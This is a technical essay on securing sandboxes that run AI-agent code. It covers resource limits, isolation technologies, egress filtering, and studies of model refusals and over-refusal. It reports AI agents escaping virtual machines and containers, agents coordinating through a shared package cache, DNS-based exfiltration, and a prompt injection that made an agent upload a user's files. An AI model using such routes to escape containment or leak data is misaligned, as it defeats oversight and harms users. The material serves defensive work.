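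Better reviewers still won't be able to predict what every program will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Many individual programs are easy to understand, so the larger problem for an operator is that the submitted code is often only part of what will run.

**Code that fetches more code.** In another campaign that Aqua Security describes, the submitted instructions downloaded the miner through a shortened link from a separate GitHub project. A reviewer could have read every submitted line without seeing the miner. Daytona's restricted tiers would probably have allowed the download, because they keep GitHub and the main package indexes reachable for ordinary development work, but the miner would then have had trouble contacting its mining service. An agent can also unintentionally hide a lot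 of code behind a short command, because "make test" runs whatever instructions the project contains.

How long a script runs can depend on its input. For example, a script may read a number from a file and repeat a calculation that many times. It finishes at once if the number is 100, but runs until something stops it if the number is 100 trillion. The reviewer sees the same script in both cases, and the file may not exist yet at the time of review.

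An agent usually sends a series of commands to the same sandbox, so an attacker can split an attack into jobs that each look harmless alone. One job can save some text, another can decode it, and a third can run the result. A reviewer that keeps the whole series can connect the jobs, but it has more to read at every step, and an attacker can spread the jobs over several days.

Static inspection is still useful for catching careless abuse and simple errors. If a model submits a loop with no exit condition, the platform can return the code with an explanation before running it. When a suspicious pattern has a plausible honest use, the operator can let the job run without outbound network access and with lower limits, which disrupts an honest customer's work less than a refusal.

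### The model's own refusal

An operator that also supplies the model has a check before any code exists, because the model can decline to write it. A company that only rents out sandboxes usually doesn't see this step, and its customers can submit code that no model wrote.

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), an early set of security tests, tested models with 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, including requests to break out of the container, gain extra privileges and attack other systems. The models complied with 35 per cent of requests on average, ranging from 13 to 47 per cent by model. A separate language model judged each answer, but nobody ran the code, so some attacks counted as successful might not have worked.

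Bhatt and colleagues also proposed measuring the burden on honest users with a *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. They tested models on harmless cybersecurity questions that could look suspicious. Several models refused fewer than 15 per cent, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70 per cent. An operator therefore needs to know how often a model refuses harmless requests before drawing conclusions from a high refusal rate on malicious ones.

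#### The CIRCLE benchmark

The most direct test of whether models refuse to overload a platform came in July 2025. Chua (2025), in *Running in CIRCLE?*, sent 1,260 prompts to seven OpenAI and Google models that could run code on their providers' servers. The prompts asked for heavy use of the processor, memory or disk. Sixty were "direct", such as a request to encode and decode an array of random numbers repeatedly for about two minutes. The other 1,200 combined 60 further tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a claim to be tuning a system that adds servers when load rises.

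Unlike the earlier test, CIRCLE let the models run their code. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then sorted each result into one of six outcomes: the model refused, offered a safer alternative, asked a question, wrote inadequate code, completed the task or ran out of time. The table leaves out safer alternatives, questions and inadequate code.

| Model | Refused | Completed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
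| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini both refused the most prompts and completed the most. Chua calls this a paradox, and it arose largely because other models often did neither. GPT-4.1 Mini asked a question in 37 per cent of cases, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote inadequate code in 38 per cent. The Gemini models also ran on a service that stopped code after 30 seconds, so their low completion rates are poor evidence of caution, because they could not have finished a two-minute task.

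It is also doubtful that the models should have refused. Chua kept the prompts within the usual limits of such interpreters, including 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory, to avoid causing harm. Many are therefore modest jobs that a paying customer could reasonably submit. For example, a programmer measuring memory use might ask a model to create a million small data objects, and a refusal would be annoying. The benchmark has no comparison set of ordinary heavy jobs, so it cannot distinguish good judgement from needless refusal.

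Chua concludes that cover stories weaken the models' defences, but o4-mini refused a larger share of the prompts with a cover story (7.4 per cent) than of the direct prompts (at most one of 60). Perhaps a bare request to encode some numbers contained nothing objectionable, while a story about a production system made the request look suspicious.

The measurements also have weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was the only judge and also one of the models under test, and the paper reports no check of its labels against human ones. The time limit is five minutes in one passage and three in another, which matters because timing out is one of the test's outcomes. Young and Moody (2026), in *REFUSAL EVALUATION IN CODING LLMs AND CODE AGENTS*, reviewed 13 sets of test prompts, including CIRCLE, and found that none reported a standard measure of agreement between judges on its refusal labels. They also warn against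 comparing refusal rates from different sets. For example, CIRCLE's models refused far less often than those in the 2024 test, but a request to run a long loop is much less alarming than a request to break out of a container.

There appear to be no published CIRCLE results for current models, and the seven it tested are now well behind them. The newer *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents waste resources during a task, not whether they refuse a request to do so. It uses a language model to read the agents' logs and flag infinite loops, oversized files and failed commands that the agent keeps repeating. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) found few benchmarks on resource consumption, and the ones it lists mostly concern models that produce too much text or reason for too long. No public figures show whether current models refuse more often than o4-mini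 did or distinguish better between a heavy job and an abusive one.

#### Using a refusal as a signal

Even a much higher refusal rate would not protect the host. An attacker can reword the request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or write the code with another model and ask this one only to run it. An agent can also enter an infinite loop by mistake, with no suspicious request for the model to refuse. Bhatt and colleagues therefore rely first on a hardened sandbox and treat refusals as an additional layer.

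A refusal is some evidence that an account is abusive. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to abusers, and that in one week the model refuses at least one request from 30 per cent of the abusers and 1 per cent of everyone else. A list of the accounts with refusals would contain 30 abusive accounts and 999 honest ones. If the operator suspended them all, about 97 per cent of the suspensions would be mistakes. But the list contains only about 1 per cent of all accounts, and abusers are roughly 30 times as common on it as on the whole platform.

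The operator should therefore record refusals and the reasons for them, and combine them with other evidence. An old account with one refusal about a password-protected archive needs no action. If a two-day-old account rewords the same refused request six times and shares a payment card with another account doing the same, a person should review it, perhaps with lower limits on the account in the meantime. The operator should not trust an account more because it has no refusals, since a careful attacker would avoid them.

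## Limiting what a single job can consume

Some jobs that pass screening will loop forever, fill a disk or mine cryptocurrency, so the platform caps the resources each job can use, whatever its code is for. These caps do not stop a job from breaking out of its sandbox, so the platform needs other defences against that. A tenant can also overload the platform by running thousands of jobs that each stay within the caps.

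### Control groups

Most of these platforms run on Linux, where the main tool for limiting a job is the *control group*. The kernel puts a job's processes into a group, then measures and limits what the group uses. Any process the job starts joins the same group, so a program can't escape its limits by splitting into several processes. *Control Group v2*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the current version, in which a job has no limit on processor time, memory or the number of processes until someone sets one.

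**Processor time.** The operator can set a weight, a quota or both. Weights matter only when jobs compete. If two jobs with weights of 100 and 200 both need the same core, the first gets a third of it and the second two thirds, but either can use the whole core while the other is idle. A quota applies even on an idle machine. The kernel normally counts in periods of 100 milliseconds, so a job limited to two cores gets 200 milliseconds of processor time in each period. Once the job has used that, the kernel suspends it until the next period. The program receives no error but runs more slowly, sometimes unevenly. With eight threads running at once, it uses up its quota in 25 milliseconds and is suspended for the other 75.

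**Memory.** The documentation recommends a soft limit as the main control. When a job exceeds it, the kernel slows the job and tries to free memory, but never kills anything. This gives a monitoring program time to grant more memory or end the job. At the hard limit, the kernel kills a process if it cannot free enough memory. By default, it may kill only one process and leave the rest of the job running. For example, it may kill a database and leave a test waiting for it. Operators can have the kernel kill the whole job instead, which gives the model a clear failure to respond to.

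A job can use much more memory than it needs. For example, a job that saves a large download can fill its allowance with cached file data, but would run just as fast with much less. If the host has swap space (disk space used as overflow for memory), that needs its own limit. Otherwise a job that reaches its memory cap can continue into swap and slow the disk for every job on the host.

**Processes.** A program that keeps copying itself can use up a machine's supply of processes before it reaches its memory limit. Starting from one process, 15 doublings produce 32,768, which was long the default maximum for an entire Linux machine. At ten milliseconds per doubling, that takes 0.15 seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. A limit of 256 stops the growth after eight doublings, but the 256 processes keep running and trying to copy themselves, so a time limit still has to end the job. Threads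 also count towards the total, and a very low limit will break legitimate programs that do many things at once.

**Disk.** Control groups can limit the rate of a job's reads and writes, in bytes or operations per second, and the kernel delays any that exceed the limit. Control groups do not limit disk space, so the operator needs a file system quota or a fixed-size virtual disk for that. When a program runs out of space, its writes fail with an error.

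The write limit also doesn't cover every write. Programs normally write into memory, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel can attribute these delayed writes to the right job on only five file systems, including ext4 and XFS. On any other, it attributes them to the machine as a whole, so the job's write limit doesn't apply to them.

### Network, output and time

Control groups have no built-in cap on network traffic, so platforms usually limit its speed at the sandbox's virtual network card or at a proxy server. A job limited to 10 megabits a second can still send 4.5 gigabytes in an hour. An operator who pays for traffic by the gigabyte therefore also has to count each job's traffic and block its connection when the allowance runs out.

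Output needs a cap because the platform stores it outside the sandbox, where the job's disk quota does not apply. The DeepSeek agent that endlessly printed "y" would have hit such a cap almost at once. If the platform just stops reading at the cap, the small buffer that holds the program's output fills and the program waits, occupying its sandbox until the job's time runs out. It is better to end the job, or to keep reading and discard the excess. The platform should save the last part of the output as well as the first, because error messages usually come at the end.

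Elapsed time and processor time need separate limits. A job waiting for a website that never replies uses almost no processor time but still occupies a worker. When a job reaches either limit, the platform has to end every process in the job. If it ends only the initial process, a background process can keep mining cryptocurrency in a sandbox that the control plane lists as free.

Providers publish only some of these limits. In July 2025, Chua reported a documented time limit of 30 seconds for Google's interpreter but found none in the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic or the French AI company Mistral. E2B's one-hour limit for new users applies to running sandboxes, whereas OpenAI's 20-minute limit applies only to idle ones. A customer can measure an unpublished time limit by running a script that prints the time every second until the platform stops it.

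### Where microVMs enforce limits

With a microVM, the operator sets the number of virtual processors, the memory and the disk size before the machine starts, and the guest kernel inside it cannot allocate more. A self-copying program fills the guest kernel's process table but not the host's. If a program needs too much memory, the guest kernel kills it.

The host must also limit what each microVM uses. According to AWS, its open-source microVM software, Firecracker, adds less than 5 MiB of memory per microVM, so thousands fit on one machine, where they share the disks, network connection and processors. Firecracker can limit the bandwidth and operations per second of each virtual disk and network card if the operator configures it to. By default, it also lets the operator create more virtual processors than the host can run at once. A companion program, the jailer, therefore puts each microVM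 into a control group on the host. The jailer can also limit the size of the files that the microVM's process writes and the number of files it has open. The example in Firecracker's jailer manual sets these limits to 250 megabytes and 1,024 files.

### Overselling

Suppose a host with 64 GiB of memory runs 40 sandboxes, each capped at 4 GiB. The operator has promised 160 GiB, two and a half times what the host has. This practice, called *overselling*, is normal because most jobs, like those on DeepSeek's platform, use far less than they request. The design paper *Firecracker* notes that sharing a machine saves more money the more workloads it can hold.

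If idle jobs use 1 GiB each, the 40 sandboxes take up 40 GiB and leave 24 of the host's 64 GiB free. A job that goes from idle to its cap needs another 3 GiB, so eight jobs at their cap fill the host exactly, and a ninth would raise the total to 67 GiB. The host's own software needs memory too. If it takes 4 GiB, only six jobs can reach their cap.

If the memory caps on a host's jobs add up to more than the host has, the host can run out of memory while every job is still under its cap. The kernel then starts killing processes, usually large ones, so a tenant can lose a job that used no more memory than the tenant paid for.

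How likely this is depends on whether jobs peak together. Sandboxes from one training run are not independent, because they may all start the same memory-intensive test suite within a few seconds, and then all 40 need 4 GiB. If they were independent and each spent 5 per cent of its time at the cap, nine or more would be there at once for about 11 seconds a day.

AWS writes that operators can safely oversubscribe all the hardware under Firecracker microVMs. That is reasonable for processors, because jobs short of processor time only slow down. Oversubscribing memory is riskier, so the operator has to plan for peak use. One precaution is to refuse new sandboxes once actual memory use passes a threshold, such as 80 per cent. Another is to spread each training run over many hosts. Control groups can also reserve a minimum amount of memory for each job, which would protect idle jobs, but the Linux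 kernel documentation warns that reserving more than the host has can lead to processes being killed constantly.

### Work that the host does for a job

A control group covers a job's own processes. A job can also cause work in kernel threads or in services such as the system log, but the kernel does not count that work toward the job's resource use.

In *Houdini's Escape* (2019), Gao, Gu and colleagues measured how much work a container could push onto the host in this way. They used a 12-core desktop computer and a rented 36-core server that they shared with no one else. Programs that crashed repeatedly had the largest effect, because after each crash the host started a separate program, outside the container's group, to write a crash report. A container using less than a quarter of one core kept all 36 of the server's cores busy. At most, the host's total processor use was about 200 times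 the use recorded for the container. Limiting the container to 50 processes only reduced this to 144 times on the server.

A neighbouring container's score on a processor test fell by about 95 per cent on the desktop and 84 per cent on the server. Giving the two containers different cores hardly helped, because crash reporting ran on every core. An agent that reruns a crashing test in a tight loop would put the same kind of load on the host, even without malice.

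In another experiment, the container wrote nothing but repeatedly made the kernel write all pending data on the machine to disk. A neighbour's sequential writing fell to 2 per cent of its normal speed on the desktop and 13 per cent on the server, while the container's measured disk use stayed at zero. A third experiment flooded the system log. On the desktop, the host kept writing log entries long after the container had stopped, so ending a job may not immediately end the load it causes.

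These tests ran on kernels from 2018, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a current host. An operator can switch off crash reports for sandboxes, and newer control groups count delayed writes against the job that produced the data. Gao and colleagues foresaw that this accounting would not solve the problem of forced saving, because the kernel counts the work against the neighbour whose data it saves instead of the container that requested it. They suggest limiting how often a job may make such requests.

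A microVM has its own kernel, which removes some of these routes. But it still passes disk and network operations to the host, and Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Attacks are Forwarded* that this is enough to slow the neighbours down. They tested Firecracker and Kata Containers, another system that runs containers inside microVMs. In the simplest experiment, a sandbox wrote large files. Linux holds such data in memory and saves it in the background, but once unsaved data passes a threshold for the whole host, every program has to wait for the disk. The table shows how much write speed a neighbour lost for different numbers of sandboxes writing large files.

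| Host | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB machine, Kata | 93.4% | – | 96.7% | 98.2% |
| 8 GB machine, Firecracker | 86.7% | – | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| 192 GB Alibaba Cloud server, Kata | – | 94.6% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| 192 GB AWS server, Firecracker | – | 70.0% | 83.1% | 92.9% |

A larger host therefore helped less than one might expect, because two sandboxes were enough to reach the threshold even with 192 GB.

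Xiao and colleagues also made ten sandboxes open many short connections to one another until they filled the table in which the host tracks connections. Neighbouring sandboxes then lost between 45 and 60 per cent of their network packets, and a web server in one of them became unreachable. A cap on bandwidth alone would not reliably have prevented this, because the full table caused the losses, not the volume of traffic. In a further test, Firecracker sandboxes made the host emulate a hardware timer at a very high rate. One sandbox reduced a neighbour's processor performance by 3.3 per cent, and ten reduced it by 75 per cent.

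The cloud tests ran open-source software on whole rented servers, so they do not show how AWS's or Alibaba's own services would have performed. The developers confirmed all the problems. They fixed the connection table in Firecracker and two flaws that let a sandbox interfere with the host's files. For the remaining five problems, they offered mitigations that operators have to apply themselves. The main ones are turning on rate limits for the virtual disks and network cards, moving the host's helper threads into the job's control group, and disabling devices that jobs don't need.

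The accounting is still incomplete. In *Enjoy the Free Lunch, Someone Paid for Us* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues found ways for a microVM to use memory and disk space that the host does not count. They tested these methods on AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Alibaba Cloud, and estimated that a dishonest tenant could cut its bill to about 42 per cent of the proper amount. Neighbours lost up to 57 per cent of their memory bandwidth and 67 per cent of their disk throughput. An operator who bills by the control group's figures would lose money while the figures looked normal.

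Other kinds of sandbox have gaps too. *Losing the Beat* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports vulnerabilities in containers that share resources, because sharing creates a mismatch between the limits the kernel sets and the way it separates containers. WebAssembly, a format for running small programs inside a restricted interpreter, is a lighter alternative to containers and microVMs. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface* (2025) found that several of the most widely used programs for running WebAssembly restrict resources too weakly to protect the host.

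### Wrong rewards in training

When the jobs belong to a training run, a slow host can harm training without anyone reporting an outage. Suppose a correct program normally passes its tests in 12 seconds and the time limit is 20. If another job on the same host halves the program's speed, the tests take 24 seconds and the platform records a failure. Training then steers the model away from a correct answer.

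The effect is easiest to calculate where the reward depends on speed, as it does in Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOVECCODER*. They trained a model to rewrite ordinary programs so that one instruction processes several numbers at once. A wrong program earns a reward of zero. With the settings they published, a correct one earns

R = 2 + tanh(3Δ), where Δ = (T_old − T_new) / T_old.

T_old and T_new are the running times of the original program and the rewritten one. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, so a correct program earns between 1 and 3.

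A rewrite that takes half as long as the original has a Δ of 0.5 and a reward of about 2.9. If another job on the same machine makes the rewrite take three times as long as it should, Δ drops to −0.5 and the reward to about 1.1. If the slowdown pushes the correctness check past its time limit, the rewrite doesn't count as correct and presumably gets no reward.

The training method then compares several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If three of four identical rewrites earn 2.9 and the fourth times out, the three score about +0.6 each and the fourth scores −1.7, so training both encourages and strongly discourages the same code. Interference that affects one measurement and not the next does more harm than a host that is slow throughout, because a slow host increases both running times and leaves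 Δ the same.

AutoVecCoder did not test a busy host, but its sandbox is designed to avoid one. The sandbox reserves 64 physical cores for evaluation and ties each task to one of them. A program has 20 seconds to pass the correctness check and 150 seconds for the speed measurement, and the final figure is the average of three runs. Reserving cores is the most valuable of these precautions, but it does not prevent competition for memory bandwidth or disk. In the 2019 container experiments, a neighbour on a different core was affected almost as much as one on the same core. A single bad run can also distort an average of three, so a median would be safer.

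Reserving a core for every job is too expensive for most training runs, but the platform can check the host before recording a timeout as a failure. The kernel counts how often it suspended a job for using up its own quota and reports how long jobs waited for a processor. Long waits with few suspensions suggest that other jobs were using the processors, in which case the platform can rerun the test on a less busy host.

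### Testing the limits

A limit in a configuration file may not work, for example because the platform set it on the wrong group or uses a file system that does not support it. The operator can test each limit by running a small program that tries to exceed it, on a host without customers.

| Limit | Test job | Result if the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Run more busy threads than the job has cores | Total use stays at the cap and the kernel's count of suspensions rises |
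| Memory | Take memory in steps until past the cap | The whole job ends with a memory error and other jobs continue |
| Processes | Start sleeping processes one by one | The first one over the limit fails, and other sandboxes can still start theirs |
| Disk space | Write one very large file, then a great many tiny ones | Writing fails while the host still has free space |
| Disk operations | Write continuously, both directly to disk and through memory | The host's disk shows the capped rate in both cases |
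| Network | Exceed the volume allowance, then open many connections to a test server | The platform blocks the job and its neighbours lose no packets |
| Output | Print without pause | The stored log stops growing at the cap |
| Time | Sleep past the limit with a second process in the background | Both processes disappear from the host |

Chua has published the prompts for CIRCLE, the benchmark described earlier, so the operator can draw further tests from them. The operator should run the resulting code directly, because a model might refuse or simplify the task. The operator should also increase the resource amounts, which Chua kept modest.

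While each test runs, a second sandbox on the same host should repeat a fixed task and record how long it takes. If the task slows down even though the test job stays within its cap, the host is probably doing work that it does not count toward the job's usage. The operator can confirm this by comparing the host's total processor and disk use with the combined use of all the jobs' control groups. The difference should be small and not grow when a job crashes repeatedly, writes large files or opens many connections.

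The operator needs many sandboxes to test overselling. On the 64 GiB host, the operator would start all 40, leave 31 idle and raise usage in the other nine to their caps at the same time. To pass, the platform has to slow or move some jobs before the kernel starts killing processes. The operator should repeat the tests after every change of kernel, file system or sandbox software, because any of these can alter which resource use the host attributes to a job.

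## Separating a job from the host, other tenants and the network

The operator has to close two routes to stop a job from copying a neighbour's files, because resource caps do not prevent this. One route leads through the sandbox software to the host, where an intruder could reach every other job on the machine. The other leads over the network to other sandboxes, the platform's internal services and the internet.

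### Four kinds of sandbox

Every program uses *system calls* to have the operating-system kernel open files, start processes and send data. The kernel carries out these calls with full control of the machine, and a hostile program that finds a call the kernel handles wrongly may gain that control. Sandboxes differ mainly in which software receives the job's calls.

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the job's system calls. It gives the container a separate view of files, processes and network connections, and a filter can block calls that the job should not need. To reach the host, a hostile job must exploit either a flaw in the host kernel, through a call that is still allowed, or a mistake in the container's settings. Flaws in the Linux kernel have become cheap to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that one automated run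 confirmed 948 flaws that would let an ordinary program gain administrator rights, and generated patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A strict filter probably prevents a container from reaching many of these flaws, but an attacker needs only one that the filter misses.

gVisor, open-source software from Google, puts a second kernel between the job and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, handles the job's calls itself and makes only a small, filtered set of calls to the host. A hostile job must first take over gVisor's kernel and then defeat the host kernel through that small set. Google wrote gVisor in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors found in kernels written in C.

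A job in a microVM makes its system calls to a guest kernel, and if it compromises that kernel, it controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it must then compromise either KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, or the *machine monitor*, a program on the host that imitates the machine's disk and network card. According to its design paper, the Firecracker monitor has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the usual general-purpose monitor, has more than 1.4 million. Firecracker's jailer program still confines an attacker who takes over the monitor. Kata Containers can use Firecracker, QEMU or other monitors, so an operator who chooses Kata also has to choose a monitor.

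Language-level sandboxes don't give the job a kernel. A WebAssembly runtime, for example, confines a program to its own block of memory and lets it call only the functions the operator has selected. A job that breaks out through the runtime or one of those functions controls an ordinary process on the host, so that process needs its own restrictions. *What if you could run untrusted code* describes vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler with a machine-checked proof that its sandboxing step produces safe code for any input. The proof does not cover the later step that writes out the processor's instructions, so users still have to trust that step.

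Permission settings in JavaScript runtimes are a weaker option. The software developer Willison (2026) notes that Deno lets users list the files and network hosts a script may reach, while Node.js only lets them turn network access on or off. Node's permissions do not protect against malicious code, according to its documentation. Deno's developers plan to stop maintaining it after another year.

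| Sandbox | Start-up | Extra cost | What may not run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Usually well under a second | Almost none | Programs that need blocked system calls |
| gVisor | Close to a container's | Low for calculation, high for opening many files | Programs that need rare system calls or their own kernel modules |
| Firecracker microVM | Up to 125 milliseconds to the guest's first program | Under 5 MiB, plus the guest system's memory | Programs that need hardware Firecracker does not imitate |
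| Kata Containers | Depends on the monitor | About 120 MiB with Firecracker, including the guest system | Very few programs |
| WebAssembly | Often under a millisecond | Low | Shell commands and most software not compiled for it |

The Firecracker figures come from its published specification, and the Kata figure from an example in the Kubernetes documentation. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls in gVisor took at least 2.2 times as long as in a container, and opening a file on storage outside the sandbox took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked file access, so an operator should measure current performance with typical jobs, such as installing packages and running a test suite.

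MicroVMs also need a host that offers hardware virtualisation. When Willison asked Claude to test a microVM product inside Anthropic's web-based coding service, the product would not start because the service was running in a Firecracker microVM without hardware virtualisation. gVisor can run on machines that lack it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that the largest providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software uses ordinary containers for speed and compatibility.

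None of these sandboxes fully prevents *side channels*, which leak one job's data to another through its effect on shared hardware, such as the processor's cache. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for containing hostile AI models, would eliminate many of these channels and add physical fail-safes, including devices that disconnect a data centre's network cables. For most platforms, putting sensitive tenants on separate hosts is more practical.

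### Escapes from virtual machines

In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, which describes a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. A researcher told an agent based on the model to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The researcher's development computer had an AMD processor and ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. After each success, the researcher made the set-up harder to escape.

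| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| QEMU, with a host kernel that lacked a recent security fix | The host froze after about an hour, before the agent could read the file |
| QEMU, with the latest kernel for Debian 12 | The agent escaped |
| A minimal QEMU and its networking library, built from the latest source code | The agent escaped |
| Firecracker | The host froze, and the agent did not escape |

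Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the agent completed only two because the first attempt just crashed the host. In its first full escape, the agent combined two flaws that developers had already fixed but that remained in Debian 12. One of the fixes had never been labelled as a security fix. The second full escape used four flaws, three of them previously unknown. The agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance, while the researcher mainly restarted the computer when it froze.

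The test shows that this agent could escape from an ordinary virtual machine, but not how often it would succeed. Trail of Bits does not say how many attempts the agent made or how long the agent spent on Firecracker. The computer was also easier to attack than a well-run host, because the researcher had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent ran outside the virtual machine and logged in to it, which may have helped it learn what software the host used. A hostile job on a commercial platform would have to work that out from inside.

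Firecracker did better, but it still uses some of the code that the agent exploited. Two of the four flaws in the last escape were in KVM, which Firecracker also uses, and the other two were in QEMU and its networking library, which Firecracker doesn't use. The host running Firecracker froze because it lacked existing fixes for known kernel flaws. On a shared platform, such a freeze would end every tenant's jobs on the machine, even if no data leaked.

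Containers held up better in a less demanding test by the security company Escape, described in a sponsored Help Net Security article, *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026). Four of Anthropic's models tried to escape from eleven containers, nine of which were deliberately misconfigured. Opus 5.5 escaped from all nine of these, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the same eight. No model escaped from the two correctly configured containers, one ordinary and one running under gVisor.

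However, each attempt had a budget of $2, while the Trail of Bits agent worked for hours. The results therefore suggest that the two sound containers resist quick, cheap attacks, but they don't show that a patient attacker would fail. The misconfigured containers are a more urgent concern, because Sonnet 5 broke out of each of the five easiest in under a minute.

Shared folders can weaken a virtual machine's isolation too. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* summarises a July 2026 report that researchers at Accomplish AI had enabled Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to break out of a Linux virtual machine on a Mac. The flaw was in Linux, so on its own it should have given the agent control of only the virtual machine. The agent presumably reached the Mac through something the two systems shared, which fits Accomplish AI's advice to restrict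 the agent's access to folders.

### The debate over whether sandboxing is enough

Trail of Bits recommends boundaries with little code to attack, and Linux distributions that deliver fixes quickly. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* supports the same approach and cites the security engineer Dino Dai Zovi, who argues that if AI makes flaws 10 to 100 times easier to find and exploit, unnecessary code becomes a correspondingly greater liability. In the Trail of Bits test, for example, the agent found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not use it because the researcher had turned the display off.

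Hosts on a code-execution platform are easier to patch quickly than most servers, because the operator can stop sending jobs to a host, wait for the current ones to finish and restart the machine with a new kernel. A few sandboxes run for hours, so the operator needs a deadline for ending or moving them. The platform also needs enough spare hosts to take the work during an urgent update.

The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reviews incidents in which agents escaped AI developers' own environments. One group of OpenAI's agents escaped through the package mirror that was their only permitted route to the network. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes how agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache that changed what other agents did. Green argues that replacing the cache with email or shared documents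 would provide the ingredients for a worm, since one hijacked agent could pass the instructions to the next.

A smaller machine monitor would not solve this problem, because a job in a flawless microVM could still read what another job had written to a shared cache. Giving each tenant a private cache, in turn, would not protect against a flaw in KVM. Green's example and the case for small boundaries concern different routes out of the sandbox, and an operator has to block both.

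The incidents are weak evidence that well-built sandboxes fail. The security specialist Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believed that even a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have escaped and attacked other systems in the same way, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Anthropic, which runs code from its claude.ai chat service in gVisor, describes a similar pattern in *How we contain Claude across products*. gVisor and the company's other established isolation software had been dependable, but a network filter Anthropic had written itself failed.

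CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, says that a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, but not what it may do there. An agent with permission to update one customer's record may hold a password that lets it delete the whole database. The operator or tenant also has to limit what the password allows.

Switching to gVisor or a small microVM is a well-understood step for most operators, and other companies have already tested it at scale. After that, network rules and shared services deserve most of the attention, because they are specific to each platform and few outsiders have examined them.

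### Controlling egress

A platform should begin by blocking all traffic that leaves a sandbox and then allow only what jobs need, such as downloading a Python package. A list of forbidden sites would offer little protection, since an attacker can register a new web address in minutes.

When a job requests a package, the request goes to a *proxy*, a server outside the sandbox that makes connections on the job's behalf. The proxy checks whether the package index is on the tenant's list of allowed destinations. Entries should name individual hosts, because a whole domain may include space that anyone can rent. Alderson, in *ai safety vs security*, criticises OpenAI for allowing agents to reach an entire Microsoft cloud-storage domain. Alderson also points out that OpenAI was wrong to assume that blocking the type of web request normally used for uploads would stop agents from sending data out.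 A request for a page can also carry data in the address it asks for.

Data can leak through even a single approved host. Claude Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's servers, so its filter allowed them. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter had checked the destination but not which account would receive the files. Anthropic now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. It also recommends treating approval of a host as permission to use everything it offers.

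To connect to a named server, a computer first looks up the name's numerical address. These lookups can carry messages in both directions, because a request for an invented name within a domain goes to the domain's owner, who controls the reply. According to Green, OpenAI paused some training in September 2026 after an agent used lookups to reach a remote chatbot. It is safest for the proxy to perform every lookup, so that the sandbox needs none. If jobs need lookups, they should be able to reach only the platform's own lookup server, which should answer only for allowed names.

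A proxy that allows only approved domain names must also check the IP address each name resolves to, because the domain's owner can point it at an address inside the platform. The proxy should refuse the host's own addresses, other sandboxes, the ranges reserved for internal networks and the cloud's *metadata address*. A rented machine can get its own temporary credentials from the metadata address, usually 169.254.169.254, so a job that reached it might acquire the host's permissions. The proxy must then connect to the same address it checked, because another lookup might return a different one. It must repeat these checks after every redirect and apply them to both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses.

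A job that gains administrator rights inside its sandbox can change any firewall settings there, so the host or the surrounding network needs its own rule that lets the sandbox send traffic only to the proxy. The proxy's machine needs a similar rule so that a job that takes over the proxy doesn't gain access to internal systems. Anthropic put the token check for Cowork inside the virtual machine because only software there could tell which requests belonged to the session. That is a sensible extra check, but a job that took control of the virtual machine might be able to disable it.

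The network should block incoming connections between sandboxes as well, a control that Amazon's training cluster originally lacked.

#### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw that the security startup AIR found in Vercel's sandbox service and made public in October 2026. The service allowed connections only to destinations on an approved list. AIR's researchers designed a digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove their identity, and sent it from the sandbox to an approved server. When that server processed the certificate, it sent information to an unapproved server that the researchers controlled. The filter did not block this because the sandbox itself had connected only to the approved server.

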